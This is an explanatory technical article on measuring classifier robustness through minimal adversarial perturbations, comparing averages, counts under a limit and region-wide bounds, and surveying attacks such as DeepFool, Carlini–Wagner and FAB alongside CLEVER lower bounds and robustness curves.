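# Average and worst-case robustness of classifiers: minimal adversarial perturbations over samples and over whole input regions

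## What is a minimal adversarial perturbation, and how can it be summed up over many inputs?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might assign an image of a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals, or a program file to "malware" or "harmless". It is robust to the extent that it keeps its answer when the input changes slightly. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen because it alters the answer. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such changes in neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner made a large image-recognition network give a wrong answer by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change invisible to viewers.

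The natural measure of robustness at a single input is the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation, the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. This size varies between inputs, so describing the classifier as a whole requires combining many of them. One can take their mean over a sample, count how many fall below a limit, or look for the smallest value over an entire region of inputs. These summaries can give very different impressions of how robust the same classifier is.

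### Scores, confidence and the decision boundary

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and answer with the class whose score is highest. In a neural network these raw scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, call the highest of these probabilities the classifier's confidence, and the word has that meaning from here on. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, instead define confidence as the gap between one class's score and the highest score among the others.

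The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches. The two highest logits are equal there, so in a two-class system the confidence at the boundary is exactly one half.

A one-dimensional classifier is enough to show all of this. Let the inputs be the numbers from −5 to 5, and let the logits be x for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. The classifier answers "positive" when x is at least 0 (a tie goes to the positive class) and "negative" otherwise, so its boundary is the single point 0. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the same tiny classifier in one of their proofs. Suppose that the available data consist of five samples:

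| Sample x | Predicted class | Confidence | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | negative | 95% | 3 |
| −1 | negative | 73% | 1 |
| 0.5 | positive | 62% | 0.5 |
| 2 | positive | 88% | 2 |
| 4 | positive | 98% | 4 |

Confidence rises with distance in this table, but the two are separate quantities. Multiplying both logits by ten would leave the boundary and every distance unchanged but raise the confidence at 0.5 from 62% to more than 99%.

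### Measuring the size of a change

On a line, the size of a change is simply its absolute value. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and there the size depends on a choice of norm. For a change r with components r₁ to r_d, the general formula is

‖r‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the lp norm adds up the absolute changes to the components (l1). With p = 2, it is straight-line distance (l2). As p grows without limit, it becomes the largest change to any single component (l-infinity), which Carlini and Wagner compare to a budget that applies to each pixel separately, with no limit on how many pixels change. Brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 grey image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, is a change of size 0.1 in l-infinity, 2.8 in l2 and 78.4 in l1. Because the same change can have such different sizes, a robustness figure can't be interpreted without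 knowing which norm was used.

No norm suits every task. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) think l-infinity is probably the better choice for handwritten digits. Nearly all the pixels in those images are black or white, so a modest limit on the change to each pixel prevents one digit from being turned into another. Their counterexample is a set of drawings in similar shades of grey, including a basketball and a soccer ball. Any two of these images differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel, so a change that counts as small under an l-infinity limit of 0.11 could replace one ball with the other.

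### The smallest change at one input

Once the norm is fixed, the minimal perturbation at x is

Δ(x) = inf { ‖r‖ : class(x + r) ≠ class(x) }

where x + r must also be a valid input. The infimum, or greatest lower bound, takes the place of a plain minimum because a smallest change need not exist. From x = 2 in the example, a step of exactly 2 lands on 0, which still counts as positive, and any longer step to the left crosses over. The infimum is 2 all the same. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, show that Δ(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary.

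This definition compares the classifier's predictions with each other and does not use the true label. "Changes class" therefore means a change of prediction unless the text says otherwise. Researchers can also estimate Δ on unlabelled data, a practical advantage that *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) points out. Some authors instead measure the distance to the nearest misclassified point, which is zero wherever the classifier is already wrong.

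For a linear classifier with two classes, a short derivation gives Δ exactly. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of the input's components, each times its weight. The sign of the score decides the class. To reach the boundary, a change r has to bring the score to zero, so that w·r = −f(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂. Every change that reaches the boundary must then have an l2 size of at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. The change r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂², which meets the boundary at a right angle, has exactly that size. Hence

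Δ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

In the five-sample example, the difference between the logits is x, so w = 1 and b = 0, and the formula reduces to |x|.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends the result to other norms. The denominator becomes the l1 norm of w when the change is measured in l-infinity, and the largest absolute weight when it is measured in l1. For example, with weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 10, the l2 distance is 10/5 = 2. The l-infinity distance is 10/7, or about 1.43, because both components can change by the full amount at once. The l1 distance is 10/4 = 2.5, and the smallest change alters only the component with the larger weight. With more than two classes, the distance to each rival class is computed from the differences between the two classes' logits and weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is the minimum. All these formulas assume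 that the nearest boundary point is a valid input. If reaching it would require a pixel brighter than white, the true minimum is larger.

A classifier can make no mistakes and still have a very small Δ for every input. Fawzi and colleagues construct square images of d pixels that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They then add a small amount a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that only sums the pixel values separates these classes perfectly, and Δ equals a√d for every image. For images of 5 by 5 pixels with a = 0.02, Δ is 0.1. Shifting each pixel by 0.02 is enough to reach the boundary, although the line differs from its background by 1.

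### Three summaries of Δ

Fawzi and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier as the mean of Δ over the distribution of the data. For a finite set of n samples this becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ Δ(xᵢ)

and in the example it is (3 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 4)/5 = 2.1. No "for all" appears in the formula, and it promises nothing about any particular input. The same mean of 2.1 could come from a set in which one sample sits on the boundary and the others are further away.

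The second summary fixes a perturbation limit ε and counts the samples for which a class-changing perturbation exists within it:

∃ r : ‖r‖ ≤ ε and class(xᵢ + r) ≠ class(xᵢ)

Apart from ties exactly at the boundary, these are the samples with Δ(xᵢ) at most ε. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) calls their share the adversarial frequency. With ε = 1 the example has two, at −1 and 0.5, which makes 40%. The other three samples each satisfy the opposite statement, known as local robustness:

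∀ r : ‖r‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(xᵢ + r) = class(xᵢ)

This is a guarantee, since it covers every possible change up to the limit, but it applies to only one specific input at a time. The share also doesn't show how large the distances are. It would still be 40% if the distance of 0.5 fell to 0.001, or if the distance of 4 fell to 1.5.

The third summary is the smallest value of Δ over a whole region R. A region-wide bound of ε needs a second "for all", which now ranges over the starting input as well:

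∀ x ∈ R, ∀ x′ ∈ R : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

No positive ε satisfies this on the region from −5 to 5. The region contains the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, whose distances to the boundary shrink towards zero, so the smallest distance over the region is 0. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) notes that any classifier that is not constant has inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary. A useful bound therefore has to exclude some of these inputs. The smallest distance also doesn't show how common fragile inputs are, because it is 0 both for a region full of them and for a region where almost every input is far from the boundary.

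This third summary differs from the smallest distance in the sample, which is 0.5 here. When the classifier is right on every sample, Wu and Yu call that smallest distance the minimum margin. Support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, choose their boundary to maximize it on the training data. The smallest distance is a worst case over only the five sampled points. At ε = 0.4 all five are locally robust, but the input 0.3, which is not in the sample, is not robust because a step of 0.4 to the left takes it to −0.1 and into the other class.

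The mean distance and the share of inputs within 1 of the boundary also depend on where the samples lie. If inputs were spread evenly over the region from −5 to 5, the mean would be 2.5 instead of 2.1, and the share would be 20% instead of 40%. The classifier would be the same, and the smallest distance over the region would still be 0.

Quantifiers distinguish these quantities more reliably than names do. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), authors use "global robustness" both for guarantees over all inputs and for statistics of Δ over a set of test inputs, and the field has not yet agreed on a precise definition.

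### Two ways to pose the search

All three summaries rely on finding perturbations that change the class, a problem with two standard formulations. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) derives both from one set of constraints. Given an input x, the adversary looks for an x′ that is admissible (in the set of allowed inputs), lies within a distance α of x, and changes the classifier's behaviour by at least β. Minimising α gives one formulation, and maximising β gives the other.

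Making α small means searching for Δ. Szegedy and colleagues minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to the classifier giving a chosen label and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. They fix the target label in advance, so Δ(x) is the smallest result over all labels other than the current one. Making β large starts from a fixed limit on the change. Dreossi and colleagues cite the example of Madry and colleagues (2017), who allow any change within a set, such as all changes of l-infinity size up to ε, and look for the one that maximises the loss, the numerical penalty for a wrong answer.

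For the sample at x = 2, with "positive" as the right answer, the standard loss at input x is ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), which grows as x falls. Minimising the change needed to alter the class gives 2. Maximising the loss with ε = 1 means searching from 1 to 3. The worst input is 1, where the loss has risen from 0.13 to 0.31 but the class is still positive, so the sample is locally robust at that limit. With ε = 3, the search covers −1 to 5 and the worst input is −1, which is in the negative class. This proves that a change of at most 3 can cause a misclassification, but the change found has size 3, above the true minimum of 2.

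*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) favours the minimising form for evaluation because a single run gives accuracy under attack at any limit. In the example, the five distances determine the share of samples that fail at every ε, except where ε exactly equals one of the distances: 20% at 0.75, 40% at 1.5 and 60% at 2.5. A search with a fixed limit has to be run again for each new limit. However, *AttackBench* (2024) explains that gradient descent, the usual tool for such searches, cannot solve the minimising form directly because the requirement that the class must change is not differentiable.

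Computing Δ exactly for neural networks is NP-hard and requires too much computation for large networks, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). In practice, researchers run minimum-norm attacks, which are approximate searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the distance an attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the class. Attacks can therefore overestimate Δ but never underestimate it. A weak search raises the reported mean and lowers the reported share of vulnerable samples, so the classifier looks more robust than it is.

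## How is the average minimal perturbation defined and estimated?

Szegedy and colleagues put a number on robustness in the same 2013 paper that drew attention to adversarial perturbations. As Fawzi and colleagues describe it, they averaged the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier misclassify each data point. In 2015 Fawzi and colleagues changed one detail. They averaged the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right:

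ρ(f) = E[Δ(x)]

E is the expectation over the data distribution. The two averages are equal if the classifier f makes no errors. Otherwise the older one is smaller, because it counts a misclassified input as 0. If the true class of the sample at −1 in the five-sample example were positive, the older average would be 1.9 instead of 2.1.

Fawzi and colleagues also contrast their average with the margin of a support vector machine, which is the minimum distance over the training points. Maximising the average can give a different boundary from maximising the margin. In the five-sample example, the boundary can move anywhere between −1 and 0.5 without changing a prediction. A support vector machine would place it halfway, at −0.25, which raises the smallest distance from 0.5 to 0.75 and the mean to 2.15. But the mean keeps growing as the boundary moves further left, because three samples lie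 to its right and only two to its left. The mean approaches 2.3 as the boundary approaches −1, where the distance to the sample at −1 shrinks to zero. Support vector machines with kernels measure the margin in a transformed feature space, whereas Δ is always a distance between inputs.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced the DeepFool attack, divide each distance by the size of the input before averaging:

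(1/n) Σᵢ ‖r(xᵢ)‖₂ / ‖xᵢ‖₂

where r(xᵢ) is the smallest perturbation that the attack found. This turns the distance into a proportion. Switching from pixel values between 0 and 1 to values between 0 and 255 no longer affects the result, and images with more pixels don't get larger figures merely because they have more pixels. For GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the average was 0.0019, so a change of about a fifth of one per cent of the image's norm was typically enough.

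Dividing by the norm makes the same change count for more in a dark image than in a bright one, since the dark image has a smaller norm. It also makes the result depend on where zero lies on the input scale. In the five-sample example, both the distance and the norm equal |x|, so every ratio is 1 and the sample at 0.5 looks as robust as the one at 4. Adding 10 to every input and moving the boundary along with them would leave all five distances unchanged but cut the mean ratio to 0.21. An average computed with the division therefore can't be compared with one computed without it.

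### No errors and a small average

In Fawzi and colleagues' images of single lines, every pixel is brighter by a if the line is vertical and darker by a if it is horizontal. The linear classifier that separates them without error is

f(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d − 1

The classifier's weights are all 1/√d, so the weight vector has an l2 norm of 1 and the distance from an image to the boundary is |f(x)|, which equals a√d for every image. It uses only the total brightness of the image, not the direction of the line.

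A quadratic classifier can use the direction instead. For images of four pixels, Fawzi and colleagues give one that factors into a product of two differences:

f(x) = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

where x₁ and x₂ form the left column and x₃ and x₄ the right. The constant a cancels in both differences, so f is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one. To reach the boundary, a perturbation has to bring one of the differences from 1 or −1 to 0. The cheapest way is to move each of its two pixels by one half, which has an l2 size of 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of a. With a = 0.05 the linear classifier's distance on the same images is only 0.1. Both classifiers have an error rate of zero, and Fawzi and colleagues take the larger average as a sign that the quadratic one has captured a stronger concept. They make this comparison only between classifiers with similar error rates,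 since a constant classifier is perfectly robust and useless.

### An upper bound from the difference between the classes

No choice of weights could have rescued the linear classifier. Suppose that two classes are equally common and that f(x) = w·x + b makes no errors. The distance to the boundary is then f(x)/‖w‖₂ in the positive class and −f(x)/‖w‖₂ in the negative class. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average inputs of the two classes. Averaging the distances cancels b and gives

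ρ(f) = w·(m₊ − m₋) / (2‖w‖₂) ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz again. Fawzi and colleagues call the distance between the class averages a measure of distinguishability. It is a property of the task, so the bound holds however one trains the classifier. In the line images the two class averages differ by 2a at every pixel. Half the norm of that difference is a√d, exactly what the brightness classifier achieves.

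Errors loosen the bound. If b = 0, no input has a norm above M and the classifier errs on a share R of inputs, then

ρ(f) ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ + 2MR

The extra term appears because a misclassified input enters the average above with the wrong sign, and correcting the sign adds at most 2M per misclassified input. A linear classifier can therefore have both a low error rate and a large average minimal perturbation only if the class averages lie far apart. In many image tasks they don't, because objects of one class appear in so many positions and shapes that their average image is blurred.

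For quadratic classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues derive a similar bound that replaces each class's average input with a matrix of the average products of pairs of pixels. On the four-pixel images, the class averages are only 4a apart, while the corresponding distance between the matrices is 2 + 8a. The bound is therefore consistent with the robust quadratic classifier above, though a loose upper bound alone would not prove that such a classifier exists.

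Their experiment on handwritten fours and fives supports the same conclusion. With images scaled to an l2 norm of 1, a linear support vector machine had a test error of 7% and an average distance of 0.08. Polynomial kernels of degree 2 and 3 raised the average to 0.19 and 0.24, and the most flexible kernel tested reached 0.32 with an error of 0.5%. For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other digit was 0.72. However, these averages come from an approximate search, which can only overstate a distance. The linear machine's result can be checked against an exact formula, but the other classifiers have no such formula, so the true advantage of the most flexible one may be smaller than fourfold.

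### Searching for the nearest change of class

The search that Fawzi and colleagues used resembles that of Szegedy and colleagues. It replaces the requirement that the class must change with a penalty, and minimises

c‖r‖₂ + max(0, f(x + r) · sign f(x))

The first term penalises larger changes, and the other penalises remaining in the original class. The search repeats the minimisation for different values of c and keeps the largest one at which the solution still reaches the boundary. At x = 2 in the five-sample example, where f(x) = x, moving 2 to the left gives a penalty of 2c and staying put gives a penalty of 2. Moving gives the smaller penalty only when c is below 1, so the search returns the correct distance of 2. In a neural network, the penalised problem can have many local minima, and the search may return one that is too far from the sample.

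Carlini and Wagner's attack also uses a penalty, computed from the logits, and finds the penalty's weight by binary search. Logits matter when a network is so confident that its softmax outputs round to 0 and 1, since those outputs then provide no gradient. The attack is slow. Croce and Hein ran it with 40 steps of binary search and 10,000 iterations when they compared attacks in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

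DeepFool avoids the penalty by treating the classifier as linear, one step at a time. At the current point xᵢ it replaces f by its tangent and applies the exact formula for a linear classifier:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

DeepFool adds the step rᵢ to the current point xᵢ, linearises the classifier again at the new point, and repeats until the class changes. The perturbation is the sum of these steps, lengthened by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary. With several classes, each step is taken towards the rival class whose linearised boundary is nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough, but they state that the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

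A one-dimensional example shows why. Let f(x) = 1 − x², so that the positive class lies between −1 and 1, and start at x = 0.5. The nearest boundary point is 1, at a distance of 0.5. At the start, f is 0.75 and its slope is −1, so the tangent reaches zero at 1.25. That point is in the negative class, so DeepFool stops there with a distance of 0.75, which is 50% more than the true distance.

Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, keeps the linearisation but continues after the class has changed. It goes a tenth of the way back towards the original input and linearises again. In the example it returns from 1.25 to 1.175, where the new tangent reaches zero at about 1.01. The distance has fallen to 0.51 after one repetition. FAB differs from DeepFool in three other ways:

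- Each step mixes two projections onto the linearised boundary, one from the current point and one from the original input, so that the search doesn't drift away along the boundary.
- The projections respect the permitted range of pixel values from the outset, whereas DeepFool ignores the range and then clips values that fall outside it.
- The search can restart from random points near the input. Croce and Hein used up to 100 restarts.

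FAB also gives the same result if all logits are multiplied by a constant, because it uses only the direction of the boundary and the distance to it. Attacks that follow the gradient of the usual training loss lack this property. Croce and Hein tested a network that classifies small colour photographs and whose logits were so large that this gradient was nearly zero. Under a standard gradient attack with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the network appeared to keep an accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million, which changes no prediction, lowered this figure to 12.9%, and a better step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% without any adjustment. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases like this, where the gradient gives an attack no useful direction although small class-changing perturbations exist.

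A different approach uses the structure of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear in each. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) solve for the smallest perturbation within one region, then sample a point near the best result so far and do the same in the region containing that point. Searching every region would give Δ exactly, but there are far too many. On handwritten digits, they searched at most 500 regions from each of five starting points.

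Later attacks adjust the permitted perturbation size during the search. Fast Minimum-norm searches for the most confident misclassification within a limit, then tightens or relaxes the limit according to the result. Decoupling Direction and Norm uses the gradient only for the direction of each step. It shrinks the perturbation after a success and enlarges it after a failure. *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) cites both, along with an attack based on augmented Lagrangians, a refined penalty method. None of these attacks is reliably the strongest and, according to *Adversarial Frontiers*, different attacks, or even different settings of one attack, can return different distances for the same sample. The tightest estimate available in 2026 therefore comes from running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each sample.

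### How far a stronger attack can lower the average

When it was introduced, DeepFool lowered existing estimates of the average minimal perturbation. On a small network for handwritten digits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained an average of 0.20 relative to the size of the image, compared with 0.25 for Szegedy and colleagues' penalty search and 1.0 for the single-step fast gradient sign method. The comparison with the single-step method is somewhat unfair, since they used one step size for the whole data set, chosen so that 90% of the samples changed class. Even so, they showed that an imprecise attack could lead to wrong conclusions about whether a change to a network had made it more robust.

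Their own attack later turned out to have the same weakness. Croce and Hein measured mean l2 distances for three handwritten-digit classifiers. One was trained normally, and the other two learned from images that an attack perturbed during training, within an l-infinity limit for one and an l2 limit for the other.

| Training | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Linear regions | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
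| Ordinary | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Against l-infinity changes | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Against l2 changes | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.24 |

By DeepFool's estimates, the network trained against l-infinity changes is the most robust of the three in l2, and more than four times as robust as the ordinary one. FAB lowers that network's average from 4.95 to 1.12, barely above the ordinary network's, which leaves the network trained against l2 changes clearly the most robust. DeepFool overstates the ordinary network's average by at least 13% and the l-infinity network's by at least 340%. Errors this uneven can change the ranking of the networks, whereas overstating every distance by the same factor would not.

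Croce, Rauber and Hein had found the same overestimate by counting samples. At an l2 limit of 2, the best of the established attacks left the l-infinity network with a robust accuracy of 53.6%, even with 10,000 restarts. Their search through linear regions reduced it to 3.2%.

Attacks give upper bounds on Δ and certificates give lower bounds, and both carry over to the mean. If Uᵢ is the distance that an attack returns for sample i and Lᵢ the size that a certificate guarantees, then

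(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ Δ(xᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ Uᵢ

The true mean over the samples lies between the two averages. Using the smallest perturbation found by any of several attacks for each sample tightens the upper average.

The right-hand inequality requires a result for every sample. If an attack fails on the sample at 4 in the five-sample example and the average omits it, the remaining distances average 1.63, below the true mean of 2.1. Averages over successful attacks only, such as those in the table, can therefore be too high or too low when failures are common. If two attacks fail on different samples, their averages also cover different sets of inputs.

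### Lower bounds and the CLEVER score

A lower bound is usually derived from the gap g between the logit of the predicted class and that of a rival. The prediction holds against that rival as long as g stays positive. If g can change by at most L per unit of distance, where L is called a Lipschitz constant, a perturbation must have size at least g(x)/L to bring g to zero. For a linear classifier, L is the norm of the weight vector, and the bound is exact.

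For a neural network, multiplying together a constant for each layer gives a valid L, but often one so large that the bound is of little use. A constant that holds only within a distance R of the input is smaller. It equals the largest gradient norm in that ball, and the bound becomes

Δ(x) ≥ min(g(x)/L, R)

with the smallest value over all rival classes. In the example f(x) = 1 − x² at x = 0.5, take R = 0.6. The steepest slope between −0.1 and 1.1 is 2.2, so the bound is 0.75/2.2, or about 0.34, safely below the true distance of 0.5.

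Finding the largest gradient in a ball with thousands of dimensions is hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating it from samples and named the resulting score CLEVER. They computed the gradient at 1,024 random points in the ball, kept the largest norm, and repeated this 500 times. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 maxima and used that end as their estimate of L. The procedure needs no attack and works for large image-recognition networks.

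The score only estimates a lower bound, so it can exceed the true distance. If the sampling in the example suggested a steepest slope of 1.4 instead of 2.2, the score would be 0.54, which is more than the true distance. A true lower bound can never exceed the distance found by an attack, but some of Weng and colleagues' scores did. On Inception-v3, a large network for photographs, the score exceeded the l2 distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On two other large networks, this happened for at most 4%. They note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, but the averages for some smaller networks show larger errors. For a network with one hidden layer, attacked towards the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.599, while the attack's average distance was 0.262.

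Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. He placed a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. The network remains as vulnerable as before, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so random sampling finds gradients of zero and CLEVER is computed as if the classifier were constant. The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover this staircase, because its jumps mean it has no Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which do have a Lipschitz constant and which the samples will almost certainly miss if the ramps are narrow enough. He added that rounding inside a computer can flatten a function in the same way, without any warning to the user.

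Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know what their network contains. Such a designer can keep the staircase function when computing the output and treat it as the identity function when computing the gradient. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 photographs. For the most likely wrong class, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with colours reduced to three bits, so the masking did not inflate the score. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the unmodified network needed a perturbation of 0.206.

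That answers the objection when the evaluator knows about the staircase, but it doesn't help with masking that nobody has noticed. It also leaves the sampling error in place, which had already produced scores above the attack distance on networks with no staircase. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still includes CLEVER among the ways to estimate a local Lipschitz constant. The lower end of the range around the true mean requires a proven value of L. Proofs were slow when Weng and colleagues wrote, and finding the exact minimum for a single input could take hours on a network of a few hundred units.

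## What does the average hide, and what does a limit on perturbation size show?

Even an exact average leaves out how the distances are spread. Take two classifiers, A and B, that classify the same five samples correctly, with these minimal perturbations:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.22 |

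B has the higher mean, but a change of just over 0.1 makes it misclassify the first sample, while no change smaller than 2 makes A misclassify any sample. At a perturbation limit of ε = 1, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 80%. At ε = 3, A's robust accuracy falls to 0%, while B's is still 80%. The mean doesn't show that the better classifier depends on the limit, or that B has a fragile sample.

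### The mean as an area

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer proposed it in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) to replace measurements at a single limit. Some authors instead plot the share of samples that fail, which flips the curve vertically. A's robust accuracy stays at 100% up to ε = 2 and then drops to zero, while B's drops to 80% at ε = 0.1 and stays there until ε = 4.

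The mean distance equals the area under this curve. To see why, give a single sample a score of 1 at every ε below its distance and 0 from there on. The area under that step has height 1 and width Δ(x), so

Δ(x) = ∫₀^∞ 1[Δ(x) > ε] dε

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Averaging both sides over n samples gives

(1/n) Σᵢ Δ(xᵢ) = ∫₀^∞ S(ε) dε

where S(ε) is the share of samples whose distance exceeds ε. For A the area is 1 × 2 = 2. For B it is 1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.22. The areas also show where B's lead comes from. Between 0.1 and 2, B falls behind by 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, and between 2 and 4 it gains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If no realistic change is larger than 2, B's whole advantage lies in a range that doesn't matter.

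S(ε) counts every prediction that stays the same, whether right or wrong, while robust accuracy counts only those that are also correct. A misclassified sample therefore fails at every ε under robust accuracy, including zero, so the robust accuracy curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The area under this curve equals the older average of Szegedy and colleagues. In the earlier five-sample example, if the sample at −1 is misclassified, this area is 1.9, compared with 2.1 for S(ε).

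A third convention leaves out misclassified samples. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues define the average this way in *Robustness Margin*. The mean over the remaining four samples is 2.375, and multiplying it by the accuracy of 80% gives 1.9 again. Under this convention, misclassifying the most fragile samples can raise a classifier's average.

### How often a classifier fails, and how badly

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani and colleagues pair the adversarial frequency, the share of inputs with a distance of at most ε, with the adversarial severity, the mean distance among those inputs alone:

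μ(ε) = E[Δ(x) | Δ(x) ≤ ε]

A smaller severity is worse, despite the name, because it means smaller changes are enough to change the classifier's output. At ε = 1, B has a frequency of 20% and a severity of 0.1. A has a frequency of zero, so its severity is undefined. At ε = 3, A has a frequency of 100% and a severity of 2, while B's figures are unchanged. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

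Severity can be misleading by itself. In the earlier five-sample example, the distances of 1 and 0.5 give a frequency of 40% and a severity of 0.75 at ε = 1. If the distance of 1 rises to 1.5, the frequency falls to 20%, and the severity falls to 0.5 because the average no longer includes the mildest failure. The lower severity looks like a deterioration, although no sample has become more fragile.

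To estimate the distances, Bastani and colleagues searched only the region around each input in which a ReLU network is linear. They kept each unit on or off, as it was at the original input. Finding the smallest l-infinity change that gives the runner-up class the highest score then becomes a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. They added constraints only when a provisional solution violated them, which cut the time for one image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

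This linear-program search covers one region and one rival class, so it can understate the frequency. Even so, it found a frequency of 7.15% on LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, compared with 1.32% for the older search of Szegedy and colleagues, with a limit of 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The single-step fast gradient sign method changed the class of only one of the 10,000 test images.

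They then continued LeNet's training for two rounds with added images that one of the searches had perturbed, and measured the results with both:

| Network | Frequency, older search | Frequency, linear program | Severity, older search | Severity, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned with the older search | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Tuned with the linear program | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

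The older search finds a quarter fewer failures in the network tuned with it, which makes that network look like the best of the three. The linear program shows almost no improvement in the same network, which had overfitted to one method of finding perturbations. The network tuned with the linear program may also have overfitted, since it improved most under the search that supplied its training images, but this is less likely because it improved under both.

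The method measured much lower robustness in a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The frequency was 61.5% and the severity only 2.82 of the 255 pixel levels. Tuning with the linear program changed these figures to 59.6% and 3.88.

### Rankings that depend on the limit

Reversals like that between A and B also occur among real networks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested five CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. Converted from error rates, their robust accuracies under l-infinity changes were:

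| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| On a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| For wide margins, and on attacked images | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| For wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The network trained on attacked images is the best of the five at the smallest limit and the worst of the four robust ones at the largest. Risse and colleagues point out that all three limits are in the usual range for this data set, so a paper could report any of them without seeming to have picked a favourable one. They examined 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one limit.

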